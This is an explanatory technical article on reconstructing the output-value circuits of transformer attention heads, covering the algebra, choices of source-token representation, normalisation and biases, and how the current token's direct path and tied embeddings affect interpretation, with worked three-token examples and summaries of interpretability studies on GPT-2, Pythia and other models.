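# Reconstructing the output-value circuits of attention heads in transformers

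## What is the output-value circuit of an attention head?

A transformer language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The output-value circuit (OV circuit) of a head is the linear map that converts the contents of a position the head attends to into the vector the head adds at the receiving position. Multiplying this map by the model's input and output matrices gives a table with one column for each token the head might attend to and one row for each token that might come next. Each cell shows how much attending to the column's token changes the score of the row's token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out the algebra on toy models of at most two layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*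 (2021), and later papers have mostly kept their notation.

### From text to logits

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 in the toy models. In the equations, each token is a one-hot vector $t$, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column per token, so the product $W_E t$ is that token's column, a much shorter vector of typically 768 numbers in these models.

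The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, and it starts as the token's embedding. Every later component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component, MLPs and attention heads. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions.

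The unembedding matrix $W_U$ comes after the last layer. It has one row per vocabulary token and turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them.

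### What a head writes

Take one head, a destination position $i$ where it writes, and the source positions $j$ it can attend to, which are $i$ itself and everything before it. The usual description has three steps. The head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$ at each source. It averages the value vectors using attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Then it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. Since the attention weights are plain numbers, $W_O$ can slide inside the sum:

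$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

In practice, code stacks the averaged values of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one big matrix, because that runs faster. This gives the same result as splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's averaged values by its block, and adding up the outputs. Each block is one head's $W_O$, so each head has its own $W_O W_V$.

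The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are computed from two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The head takes the dot product of the query $W_Q x_i$ at the destination with the key $W_K x_j$ at each source, divides it by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax over the sources. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in $A_{ij}$ and make up the QK circuit, which determines how much weight each source gets. $W_O$ and $W_V$ appear only outside $A_{ij}$ and make up the OV circuit, which determines the vector that each source contributes, before it is scaled by its weight.

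Word order mostly enters through the QK circuit. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys relative to each other by an amount that depends on the distance between their tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) places this rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in its formulas, with nothing between $W_O$ and $W_V$. A given source vector therefore makes the same contribution from two tokens back as from two hundred, apart from scaling by its attention weight. The separation is a little less clean in models that add a position vector to the residual stream, because $W_V$ then acts on the position as well as the token.

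Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of this split, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Here "keep" is the source, and its contribution is one fixed vector that raises both "mind" and "bay". The destination word can change how strongly the head attends to "keep", but not which of the two words the vector raises. They often found such errors in their one-layer models.

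### The logits of a one-layer model

Now put the head into the simplest model that has one: a single attention layer, no MLPs, no normalisation and no biases. Leaving out the biases costs little. A bias added to every value vector, for instance, passes through the average unchanged because the attention weights sum to 1, so it ends up as a constant added to the logits. (Normalisation is a more serious omission and gets its own section.)

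At position $i$ the residual stream starts as $W_E t_i$. The heads add their outputs, and $W_U$ multiplies the sum. Expanding the product gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which runs from the current token's embedding straight to the output and can change the prediction one would infer from a head alone. Every other term belongs to one head. The matrix in brackets is that head's expanded OV matrix, the vocabulary-by-vocabulary table from the opening paragraph. Multiplying it by the one-hot vector $t_j$ selects the source token's column. Ferrando and colleagues write the matrix in transposed form, as $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, with source tokens along the rows, so how to read a heatmap's axes depends on which convention it uses.

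The only nonlinear step left in this model is the softmax inside $A$. Elhage and colleagues avoid it with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing queries and keys. The output is identical, but with the patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and each source token's share of each logit is a single number equal to its attention weight times a table entry. This linear function applies only to the recorded prompt, because changing a token would usually change the real attention pattern but not the frozen one.

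### Three tokens by hand

Suppose the vocabulary is just A, B and C, and the residual stream has three dimensions. Let the embedding be $\sqrt{2}$ times the identity matrix, and let the unembedding be its transpose (a design known as tied embeddings). One head has this expanded OV matrix:

| Change in the logit of | attending to A | attending to B | attending to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
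| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The embedding and unembedding together contribute a factor of $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$, so the matrix $W_O W_V$ must be half of this table. We can check this with the first column. A's embedding is $(\sqrt{2}, 0, 0)$. The OV matrix multiplies it by 1.5 and the unembedding multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $(3, 0, 0)$.

The prompt is "A B", so B is the destination. Say the QK circuit gives A an attention weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for B itself. The head then adds

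$$0.8\,(3,0,0) + 0.2\,(0,3,1) = (2.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$$

to the logits of A, B and C. It favours A. If these were the only logits, A would get a probability of about 0.78. The table alone would not have told anyone that, because it has an equally large entry for B raising B; the attention weights settle which column dominates. At weights of 0.5 and 0.5 the head would add $(1.5, 1.5, 0.5)$ and leave A and B level.

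If we freeze the attention weights at 0.8 and 0.2 and replace the A in the prompt with a C, the equation gives the head's contribution as $0.8\,(0,1,3) + 0.2\,(0,3,1) = (0, 1.4, 2.6)$. In the running model, this replacement might also change the attention weights.

### What the weights do and do not pin down

In the toy models, a head's value vectors typically have 64 numbers, while the residual stream has 768. Everything the head moves must pass through those 64 numbers, so its 768 by 768 OV matrix has rank at most 64. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a head can therefore read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. The expanded table has the same rank limit. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, it has 2.5 billion entries, but every column is a weighted sum of the same 64 or fewer patterns of logit changes. The columns of the table in the three-token example are linearly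 independent, so a head needs a dimension of at least three to produce that table exactly.

The two factors $W_V$ and $W_O$ are much less meaningful than their product. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains that, for any invertible matrix $\Gamma$ of the head's dimension, replacing $W_O$ by $W_O\Gamma$ and $W_V$ by $\Gamma^{-1}W_V$ leaves the head unchanged because $\Gamma\Gamma^{-1}$ cancels, although rounding in low-precision storage can leave a small discrepancy. A 64-dimensional head therefore has 4,096 free parameters that don't affect its behaviour. Where several heads share one value matrix, as in some architectures, the same $\Gamma$ has to go into each of their output matrices, and each head still has its own product. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used this invariance in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* to match heads from separately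 trained models by comparing their QK and OV products instead of the factors.

Ignoring this freedom can lead to serious errors. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) scaled query matrices up and key matrices down by the same factor, which leaves a head's attention unchanged, and then ranked heads for removal by the size of their gradients. In one sentiment classifier, two versions that made identical predictions lost different heads, four out of 22. Afterwards one version scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%. Kim shows that $W_V$ and $W_O$ can be rescaled in the same way. The length of a value vector, which Elhage and colleagues use to weight some of their attention diagrams, is therefore suspect too, because a general $\Gamma$ changes it without changing what the head does. The length of $W_O W_V x_j$ stays the same under any such change.

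Even the product $W_O W_V$ is not unique, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get the same model with different numbers in $W_O W_V$. The expanded table would still be the same, since its rows and columns are tokens, and this is a good reason to multiply in $W_E$ and $W_U$.

All of this depends on there being nothing between $W_V$ and $W_O$ except the attention average. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate there, computed from the destination's own vector, that scales each number in the averaged value by a factor between 0 and 1. The effective matrix becomes $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, with a different gate $g_i$ at every destination, so the head no longer has one table. A gate with a single number per head would only rescale the table.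 In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761, which gives designers an incentive to use it.

### What "reconstructing" means

Reconstructing an OV circuit means multiplying the trained matrices $W_E$, $W_V$, $W_O$ and $W_U$ together and reading the head's token-to-token behaviour from the product, without running the model on any text. A single column is quick to compute. Multiplying a token's embedding by $W_V$, $W_O$ and $W_U$ in turn gives the logit changes, and sorting them shows what the head promotes and suppresses when it attends to that token. The full product has an entry for every pair of tokens, which is too many to read, so people also compress it into summary numbers such as the copying score, which measures how far tokens tend to raise their own logits.

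Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reconstructed this table for a model with a vocabulary of only six names and two marker tokens, small enough to show in full. Each prompt contains two names, one of them repeated, and the model has to produce the other one. A model with a single head fails at this task, though its table looks much like the three-token one, with each name strongly raising its own logit and slightly lowering the rest. The final token attends about equally to both names, so both logits rise and each name gets a probability near 0.5. The table correctly describes what the head does with a name it attends to, and the failure comes from the QK circuit, which determines how much it attends to each name. Adding a second head in the same layer was enough for perfect accuracy.

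In a one-layer model like this, the source vector $x_j$ is the token's embedding plus any position vector, so $W_E$ is the right matrix to put at the end of the product. In a deeper model, the input to a head in a later layer also includes everything that earlier layers have added to the embedding.

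## What should represent the source token in the reconstruction?

What earlier layers add to a source position depends on the rest of the text, so no single matrix supplies a later head's input for a token in general. Anyone who wants a table has to choose a vector $r(t)$ to stand for token $t$. The token's column is then

$$W_U W_O W_V\, r(t)$$

Choosing $r(t) = W_E t$ gives the expanded OV matrix of the one-layer model. Other choices give different tables for the same head. Suppose the head from the three-token example sits in a second layer, and the first MLP takes A's embedding $(\sqrt{2}, 0, 0)$ and writes $(0, \sqrt{2}, 0)$, which is B's embedding. If we ignore normalisation, A's column is $(3, 0, 0)$ from the raw embedding, $(0, 3, 1)$ from the MLP's output and $(3, 3, 1)$ from their sum. The first column describes a head that copies A, the second a head that turns A into B, and the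 third a head that promotes A and B equally.

### Raw embeddings and position vectors

For a head in the first layer, the raw embedding is the right choice, apart from position, because no MLP has run yet. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses it there for that reason. For deeper heads, the raw embedding is one of many parts of the input, and it may be a small one. Because the OV matrix is linear, using the raw embedding still gives that part's contribution correctly, up to normalisation.

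Some models also add position to the source vector. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2-small (Layer 0, Part 1)* explains that GPT-2 does this with a learned 1,024 by 768 matrix, which has one vector for each position in the text. In the first layer, this adds a second table, $W_U W_O W_V W_{pos}$, with a column for each position instead of each token. The head's contribution from a source is the token's column plus the position's column, both scaled by the attention weight. After the first MLP, the two are harder to separate because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to their sum. Models with rotary embeddings don't have this problem.

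### The effective embedding

A common choice for deeper heads is the effective embedding, which is what the first MLP makes of a token on its own. The recipe has five steps:

1. Take the token's column of $W_E$, with no position vector.
2. Set the output of every head in the first layer to zero. The embedding then passes through that attention layer unchanged.
3. Apply the LayerNorm that precedes the first MLP, and then the MLP.
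4. Keep the MLP's output, or add it to the embedding.
5. Apply the input normalisation of the head under study, and multiply by $W_V$, $W_O$ and $W_U$.

Step 2 removes the heads' contribution, so the MLP receives only the token's own vector, with no information from other tokens. Repeating the first four steps for every token in the vocabulary gives a matrix with the same shape as $W_E$. This matrix replaces $W_E$ in the product. The result is still a table computed without any text, and its rank has the same limit.

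Papers differ at step 4. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studies a GPT-2 Small head that lowers the logits of tokens it attends to, uses only the MLP's output. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) adds that output to the embedding. If the normalisation scale is held fixed, the table from the sum equals the raw table plus the MLP-only table, so it takes little extra work to compute those two tables separately and see which dominates.

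How closely the recipe matches a running model depends on the architecture. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP of each layer take the same input in parallel. The first MLP's input therefore contains only the token's embedding, even in real text, and step 3 gives its exact output. In GPT-2, the MLP comes after the heads, so its input in real text also contains their outputs and a position vector. The effective embedding is therefore already an approximation at the first layer.

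### Deleting the raw embedding from GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues had a particular reason to distrust raw embeddings in GPT-2 Small. The model has tied embeddings, so it uses one vector both to identify a token as an input and to score it as an output. Earlier circuit studies of the model had found that when a later component depended on an input token's identity, the first MLP's output often mattered more than the embedding.

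McDougall and colleagues tested whether deleting the token embedding harms the model's predictions. They took 3,000 documents of at least 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and measured the average loss (the prediction error; lower is better) over the first 1,024 positions. Then they ran the model again, subtracting each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output. The loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044. They credit Ryan Greenblatt with finding the effect first.

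Subtracting the embedding gave a tiny improvement of 0.003, when one might have expected it to do serious damage. Evidently the later layers can get the token's identity from what the first layer has written. This is good evidence for leaving the embedding out at step 4, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the recipe, because the first MLP ran normally in the experiment, with attention switched on and position included. The test also doesn't isolate what heads read, because the subtraction removes the embedding from the final logits too. Tied embeddings tend to make a token predict itself there, so removing them could improve the logits enough to hide a small loss elsewhere.

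### Input normalisation and biases

Step 5 involves a LayerNorm, which the one-layer equations left out. *Further Comments*, a set of notes for users of an interpretability software library, breaks it into four operations: subtract the vector's mean from every entry, divide by the spread $\sigma(x)$, multiply each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$, and add a learned bias $\beta$. Let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean. With a value bias $b_V$, the head's output from a single source is

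$$W_O\big(W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b_V\big) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, W_O \underbrace{W_V\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, C}_{\text{new } W_V}\, x \;+\; W_O \underbrace{(W_V \beta + b_V)}_{\text{new } b_V}$$

Centring and the gain fold into the value matrix exactly, and the LayerNorm's bias folds into the value bias. As in the one-layer model, the value bias contributes the same vector whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library's documentation, gives the last step, which is to move these constants out of the heads and into one output bias for the layer:

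$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h W_O^h\, b_V^h$$

The same code handles RMSNorm, a variant without centring or bias, if the user switches off the options for those two.

The division by $\sigma(x)$ is the only part of the normalisation that cannot be folded into a fixed matrix, because no fixed matrix gives the same output when $x$ is doubled. For any chosen $r(t)$, one can compute $\sigma(r(t))$ and divide by it, as Xiao and colleagues do. But a running model computes $\sigma$ from the full source vector, which includes everything that earlier layers have added, and its value varies from one text to the next. If those additions double $\sigma$, the token's own contribution halves.

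The damage is limited because $\sigma(x)$ is a single positive number for each source position, so it rescales a whole column without changing the order of its entries. For example, the token that a head raises most when it attends to "France" is the same at any scale. Comparisons between columns are less reliable. Elhelo and Geva warn that the largest entries in a raw table may simply belong to tokens with long embeddings, so a list of a head's "strongest" token pairs can be biased toward those tokens.

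Leaving out the biases removes the same vector from every column, which doesn't change the differences between source tokens but can change the ranking within a column. Elhelo and Geva omit the biases from their tables and list this as a limitation. They compared the tables with the outputs of the heads in the running model, and included the value bias in those outputs. The correlations were generally high, which suggests that omitting the value bias from the tables did little harm in the models they tested.

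### Heads that count

The best-known use of the effective embedding is the search for successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) gathered tokens from eight ordered lists: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, the short forms of days and months, and letters. For each head and each token, they computed the column from the first MLP's output and compared only the rows for tokens in the same list. A head counted as a successor head if the successor had the highest entry for more than half of all the tokens. The missing $\sigma(x)$ can't affect this comparison because it is made within a column. The test is fairly lenient, since the entry for "Tuesday" has to be higher than those for the other days but not those for the other 50,000 tokens.

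They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-scoring head's score was eight times the second-highest.

The head does the incrementing, but on an input that the first MLP has prepared. To test whether the MLP had already produced the successor, Gould, Ong and colleagues decoded its output without the head, using a trained probe that estimates the model's best prediction from an intermediate layer. The probe gave the successor less than 1% of the time and more often gave an ordinary continuation, such as "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday". When they removed the MLP's neurons one at a time, they found that many of the 16 that mattered most for succession fired in regular cycles as the input number rose, most commonly once every ten numbers. A linear classifier trained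 to read the last digit of a number from the MLP's output also worked on 94 of 102 other tokens, including month names, number words and Roman numerals. The output also retains the token's identity, which another linear map recovered for 97.4% of 1,000 held-out tokens.

The table's prediction held up on real text, but it was incomplete. In all 64 prompts that required the next number or letter in a list, the Pythia head made the largest direct contribution to the correct logit of any head. On random extracts from a training corpus, succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's useful effect on the loss. But the head also completed acronyms, which a table restricted to eight ordered lists could not have shown.

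Effective embeddings are popular, but there is limited evidence that they work better than raw embeddings. Xiao and colleagues used an effective embedding to identify a head that maps an object to its category, such as "burger" to "food", and say only that the first-MLP version "gives better results". In an earlier online post on GPT-2 Small, Gould, Ho and colleagues set the output of each layer's MLP to zero in turn while the model completed prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Removing the first MLP did by far the most damage. However, that intervention affects every later component, not only the successor head.

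They also ran the reverse test, giving two late heads only the first layer's output, with that layer's heads set to zero, and forcing both to attend to the day. With one later MLP added to clean up the result, this fragment of the model got all seven days and eleven of twelve months right. An even simpler version got 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100 right. A context-free source vector was enough for this task, although it included the raw embedding as well as the MLP's output.

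Elhelo and Geva applied the first MLP in five of their six models, but got better results with raw embeddings in Llama-3.1 70B. The choice therefore seems worth testing for each model, ideally against how the heads behave when the model runs. Choosing whichever vector gives the more readable table can easily mislead the researcher.

### What earlier heads have added

Every representation so far depends only on the token, or on the token and its position, so none contains what earlier heads have moved to the source position from elsewhere in the text. The effective embedding of "Korea" is the same in "North Korea" and "South Korea", so a table built from it must assign both the same capital. When the model runs, the head could distinguish the two if an earlier head had copied "North" or "South" to the position of "Korea".

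Heads seem to use information that earlier layers have gathered at the source token. Elhelo and Geva scored heads on relations like country to capital, using tables built from single-token names, and then ran three of the models on names made of several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the table scores matched what the heads did when the model ran about as well as they had for single-token names, or better. In the rest, the correlation fell by at most 0.13. The final token of a long name rarely identifies the country by itself, so earlier layers had presumably assembled the name there in a form that the same OV matrix could use. This is encouraging for using the OV matrix, but it also means that the column for that final token would have been the wrong one to use.

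The source token's representation can be made somewhat closer to the real input without drawing on other words. McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small with each position able to attend only to itself and the start-of-text token, and took the residual stream just before layer 10. This state, which they call the context-free residual state, includes the output of all the earlier MLPs instead of just the first. They compared it with the effective embedding as an approximation of the key input to the head they studied, in cases where the head was most useful. Keeping only the part of the key input along the effective embedding lowered attention to the important source tokens by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. With the context-free residual state, the median drop was 0.06. They didn't repeat the test for values, but a head computes its keys and values from the same source vector,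 so the effective embedding probably misses something there too.

The remaining option is to run the model and use the actual vector $x_j$ at the source. With its true $\sigma(x_j)$, this gives exactly what the head writes from that position, including anything that earlier heads added there. It is the right choice for explaining a particular prediction, but the resulting column is specific to one occurrence of a token in one text.

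## How does the current token's own path to the output change the result?

A head's table describes what the head adds to the logits, but the prediction depends on the total logits. Part of that total comes from the destination token, whose embedding stays in the residual stream until the unembedding. In the one-layer equation, this contribution is the direct path, $W_U W_E\, t_i$.

### What the direct path can express

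A model with no layers would consist of the direct path alone. It would predict the next token from only the current one, so the best it could do is match the bigram statistics, the probability of each token given the one before it. Elhage and colleagues point out that in deeper models other components predict many of the same statistics, so the direct path represents those the other components miss. These often seem to be pairs that no general grammatical rule would produce, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

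The direct path depends only on the current token, so it adds the same vector to the logits after "Barack" in a news report as in a novel. If two prompts end in the same token, such as "A B" and "C B", the direct path contributes equally to both, and any difference in the output comes from the heads. The direct path still affects which token gets the highest logit.

In the three-token model, the embedding and unembedding multiply to twice the identity matrix, so the direct path adds 2 to the current token's own logit. For the prompt "A B", where B is the destination, the logits become

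$$(2.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.2) + (0,\ 2,\ 0) = (2.4,\ 2.6,\ 0.2)$$

Adding the current token's direct path changes the top prediction from A to B, although the head's table and attention weights stay the same. A's probability falls from 0.78 to about 0.43, and B's is now about 0.52. The direct path raises the share of the head's attention that A needs to be the top prediction from more than half to more than five sixths. A gets slightly less than that, 0.8.

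### A head that attends to its own position

Adding a second head that always attends to its own position, with $(0, -2, 0)$ as its column for B, cancels the 2 that the direct path added to B's logit. The total returns to $(2.4, 0.6, 0.2)$, and A is the top prediction again. Read alone, the second head looks like suppression because attending to B lowers B's logit. With the direct path included, the head removes a repeat that the path would otherwise have caused, and B's logit is no lower than in a model with neither term.

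Whenever a head puts all its attention on the current token, its contribution and the direct path apply to the same one-hot vector, so they combine into one matrix:

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + W_U W_O W_V W_E\, t_i = W_U\,(I + W_O W_V)\,W_E\, t_i$$

Only the sum of the two terms affects the output. A direct path of $(0, 5, 0)$ with a head column of $(0, -5, 0)$ would give the same logits as the pair above, as would two zero terms. No set of prompts can distinguish these models. Someone who has the weights can compute each term separately and correctly report that the head lowers B by 2, but the model as a whole doesn't suppress B, because the direct path raises it by the same amount.

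Because of the identity matrix in the middle, a head can shrink or erase information in the residual stream when $W_O W_V$ has negative eigenvalues. If $W_O W_V v = -v$, then $(I + W_O W_V)\,v = 0$, and the head erases whatever the stream held along $v$. An eigenvalue of −0.5 halves it. Elhage and colleagues found heads that have large negative eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current token. They suggest that such heads may delete information to free up space in the stream, perhaps only in some contexts. Because of the rank limit, one head can erase at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

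The ambiguity goes away if the head's attention varies. At a self-attention weight of $a$, the direct path and the second head together add $2 - 2a$ to B's logit, so the head's share can be identified as the part that changes with $a$. But at the first position of a text, the token can attend only to itself, so every head has $a = 1$. In a one-layer model, the output there depends only on $W_U\,(I + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h)\,W_E$.

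It makes sense, then, to group a head's attention to its own position with the residual stream it adds to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words and attend in both directions. At each attention layer, they summed everything that came from the token's own position, separately summed everything from other positions, and computed the length of the second sum as a share of the two lengths combined. In BERT-base, the share from other positions averaged 85.2% for the attention output alone. It fell to 22.3% when they included the vector already in the stream, and to 18.8% when they also included normalisation. *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) describes a similarly sharp drop in recommender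 models that attend only to earlier items.

In any layer after the first, these figures include more than the direct path. The vector already in the stream contains context that earlier heads moved there, and the measure counts all of it as the token's own. The lengths also don't show which logits the vectors affect, but they do show that a table built from attention alone can leave out most of what is in the stream, even before the unembedding.

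### Tied embeddings and the repeated token

The direct path of the three-token model predicts that the current token will repeat because the embeddings are tied. When $W_U = W_E^\top$, the entry of $W_U W_E$ for output token $s$ and current token $t$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $e_s \cdot e_t$. When $s = t$, this is the squared length of $e_t$, which is always positive. If all embeddings had the same length, each token's largest entry would be its own, so the direct path would predict "the" after "the". $W_U W_E$ is also symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" must get the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama", which makes the direct path a poor fit for bigram statistics.

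In an online comment, Arora compared this table in two families of models with tied embeddings. In GPT-2, the top output for a token was almost always the token itself. In GPT-Neo 125M, the top output was the token with the longest embedding, whatever the input. The difference comes from a large offset that all GPT-Neo's embeddings share. Their average length is 11.4, and their mean has length 11.

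To see why the offset matters, write each embedding as the mean plus a remainder, $e_t = m + d_t$. Then

$$e_s \cdot e_t = m \cdot m + m \cdot d_t + m \cdot d_s + d_s \cdot d_t$$

The first two terms are the same for every output token $s$, so they don't affect the softmax. The third depends on $s$ but not on the current token. This term dominates the last one because $m$ is so long, so the same output token scores highest whatever the current token is. GPT-Neo's diagonal entries are large, around 130, but the average entry in the table is about 121. So a large diagonal entry predicts a repeat only if it stands out from the rest of its column.

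When the embedding and unembedding weights are not tied, the diagonal of $W_U W_E$ need not be positive. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between each token's input and output vectors, which is the token's diagonal entry divided by the lengths of the two vectors. This similarity is 1 by definition in a tied model, but it averaged 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 in the untied Pythia-2.8B. The raw direct path in those two models therefore does not generally favor repeating the current token, although it may for particular tokens.

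Lopardo and colleagues also compared the tied matrix of one OLMo-1B model with the separate input and output matrices of another, after fitting the best linear map in each case. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 to the output matrix and only 0.525 to the input matrix. The two models' training data differed somewhat, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, which share their data, gave the same ordering. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the gradient from the output layer being much larger than the gradient from the input early in training. The columns of $W_E$ in a tied model are therefore mostly output vectors, and multiplying them by $W_U$ largely measures which tokens are alike as predictions rather than which token follows which.

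Whether this matters for a given model usually depends on its size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. The Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models. In Pythia-70M, which is untied, the embedding and unembedding matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters. In *Onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 142-million-parameter model once each way, and untying didn't clearly help. The untied version finished with a slightly higher loss, 2.813 against 2.807, despite its 39 million extra parameters.

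### Do suppressing heads form to offset the repeats?

Immediate repeats are rare in ordinary text, so a model with a strong diagonal needs something to offset it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads, which mainly lower the logits of particular tokens, may form for this reason. They studied one such head in GPT-2 Small and offer this as one of three speculative theories. The other two are that negative heads correct overconfidence in general, and that they restrain earlier heads that copy words from the context too readily.

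Some evidence supports the idea. The strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and a group of GPT models trained at Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings. The GPT-2 Small head would also suit the task because it attends to a token in the context when earlier layers are already predicting that token. If the direct path predicted a repeat of the current token, the same mechanism could make the head attend to the current position.

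The main evidence against this theory is that negative heads also appear in the Pythia models, which are untied and so have no such diagonal to offset. The heads are weaker there, so tying might still strengthen them, but Pythia was also trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, and that could explain the difference instead. The tokens that the GPT-2 Small head suppresses least include function words such as "of", "the" and "to". This fits the theory, because these words have shorter output vectors than average and so smaller diagonal entries to offset. However, McDougall and colleagues note that the other two theories predict the same exception. Short output vectors might also make the model less confident about function words, and there is little reason to copy "of" just because it appeared earlier.

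The order in which heads develop during training offers better evidence. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracks how Pythia models learn to choose between two names in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears once, but early in training the models prefer the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose correctly on only 31.7% of prompts, well below chance. By then, a set of copying heads was already raising the repeated name's logit. The head that lowers this logit in the finished model hardly lowered it at that step, and put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. Both its attention to that mention and its effect on the logit grew as accuracy recovered.

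The copying theory would predict this order. The direct path also can't explain the early preference for the repeated name, because it adds the same vector after "to", the current token in these prompts, whichever name the sentence repeats. To check that the later head mattered, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted its final parameters into the early model. Across three model sizes, this recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

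Tied embeddings are therefore not necessary for a suppressing head to form, but they could still be one cause in GPT-2, where these heads are strongest. McDougall and colleagues propose testing this by checking, early in a tied model's training, whether the head that later becomes negative attends to its own position.

### Reading the direct path in GPT-2

The raw direct path of GPT-2 Small, taken literally, predicts that the current token will repeat. But when McDougall and colleagues deleted the token embedding, which also removed the direct path, the loss fell very slightly. If $W_U W_E$ were supplying useful predictions that nothing else supplied, the loss should have risen.

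Two explanations seem possible. Later components may write vectors that cancel the embedding's push towards repeating the current token. Deleting the embedding would then leave those vectors behind and lower the current token's logit even further, but this would hurt predictions little because immediate repeats are rare. Alternatively, the embedding may be small compared with everything else in the final vector, so that little of it survives the final normalisation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured an average over many texts, so the direct path could still matter for particular tokens. Under either explanation, multiplying $W_U$ by $W_E$ does not give the model's own bigram predictions.

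A more realistic version of the current token's path includes the first MLP. Suppose that in the three-token model an MLP turns B's embedding into $(0, -\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2})$. The unembedding turns this into logit changes of $(0, -2, 2)$, and adding the direct path's logits gives $(0, 0, 2)$. The direct path alone predicts B after B, but the two paths together predict C after B. Both paths depend only on the current token, so varying the earlier context would not reveal that there are two.

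Trained models seem to work somewhat like this. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a model that can make bigram predictions. They kept the embedding, unembedding and normalisation unchanged and trained a mask that set most other parameters to zero, so the direct path was always fully available. Even so, reproducing the bigram statistics well took about 10 million more parameters in GPT-2 and Pythia models of every size they tried. More of these were in the first MLP than in any other layer. In Pythia-1B, the prediction errors of a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model.

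The first layer also changes the direction of the residual stream. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the input embeddings and to the final vectors, and measured the rotation in each map. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer reduced the median rotation needed to reach the final vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, and increased the rotation needed to return to the input embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees. Pythia shows the same concentration of change in the first layer. Because its input and output embeddings are untied, its first MLP has no built-in prediction of a repeated token to undo, so that can't explain the concentration there. In both kinds of model, the first MLP apparently does most of the conversion from the current token to a prediction of the next one.

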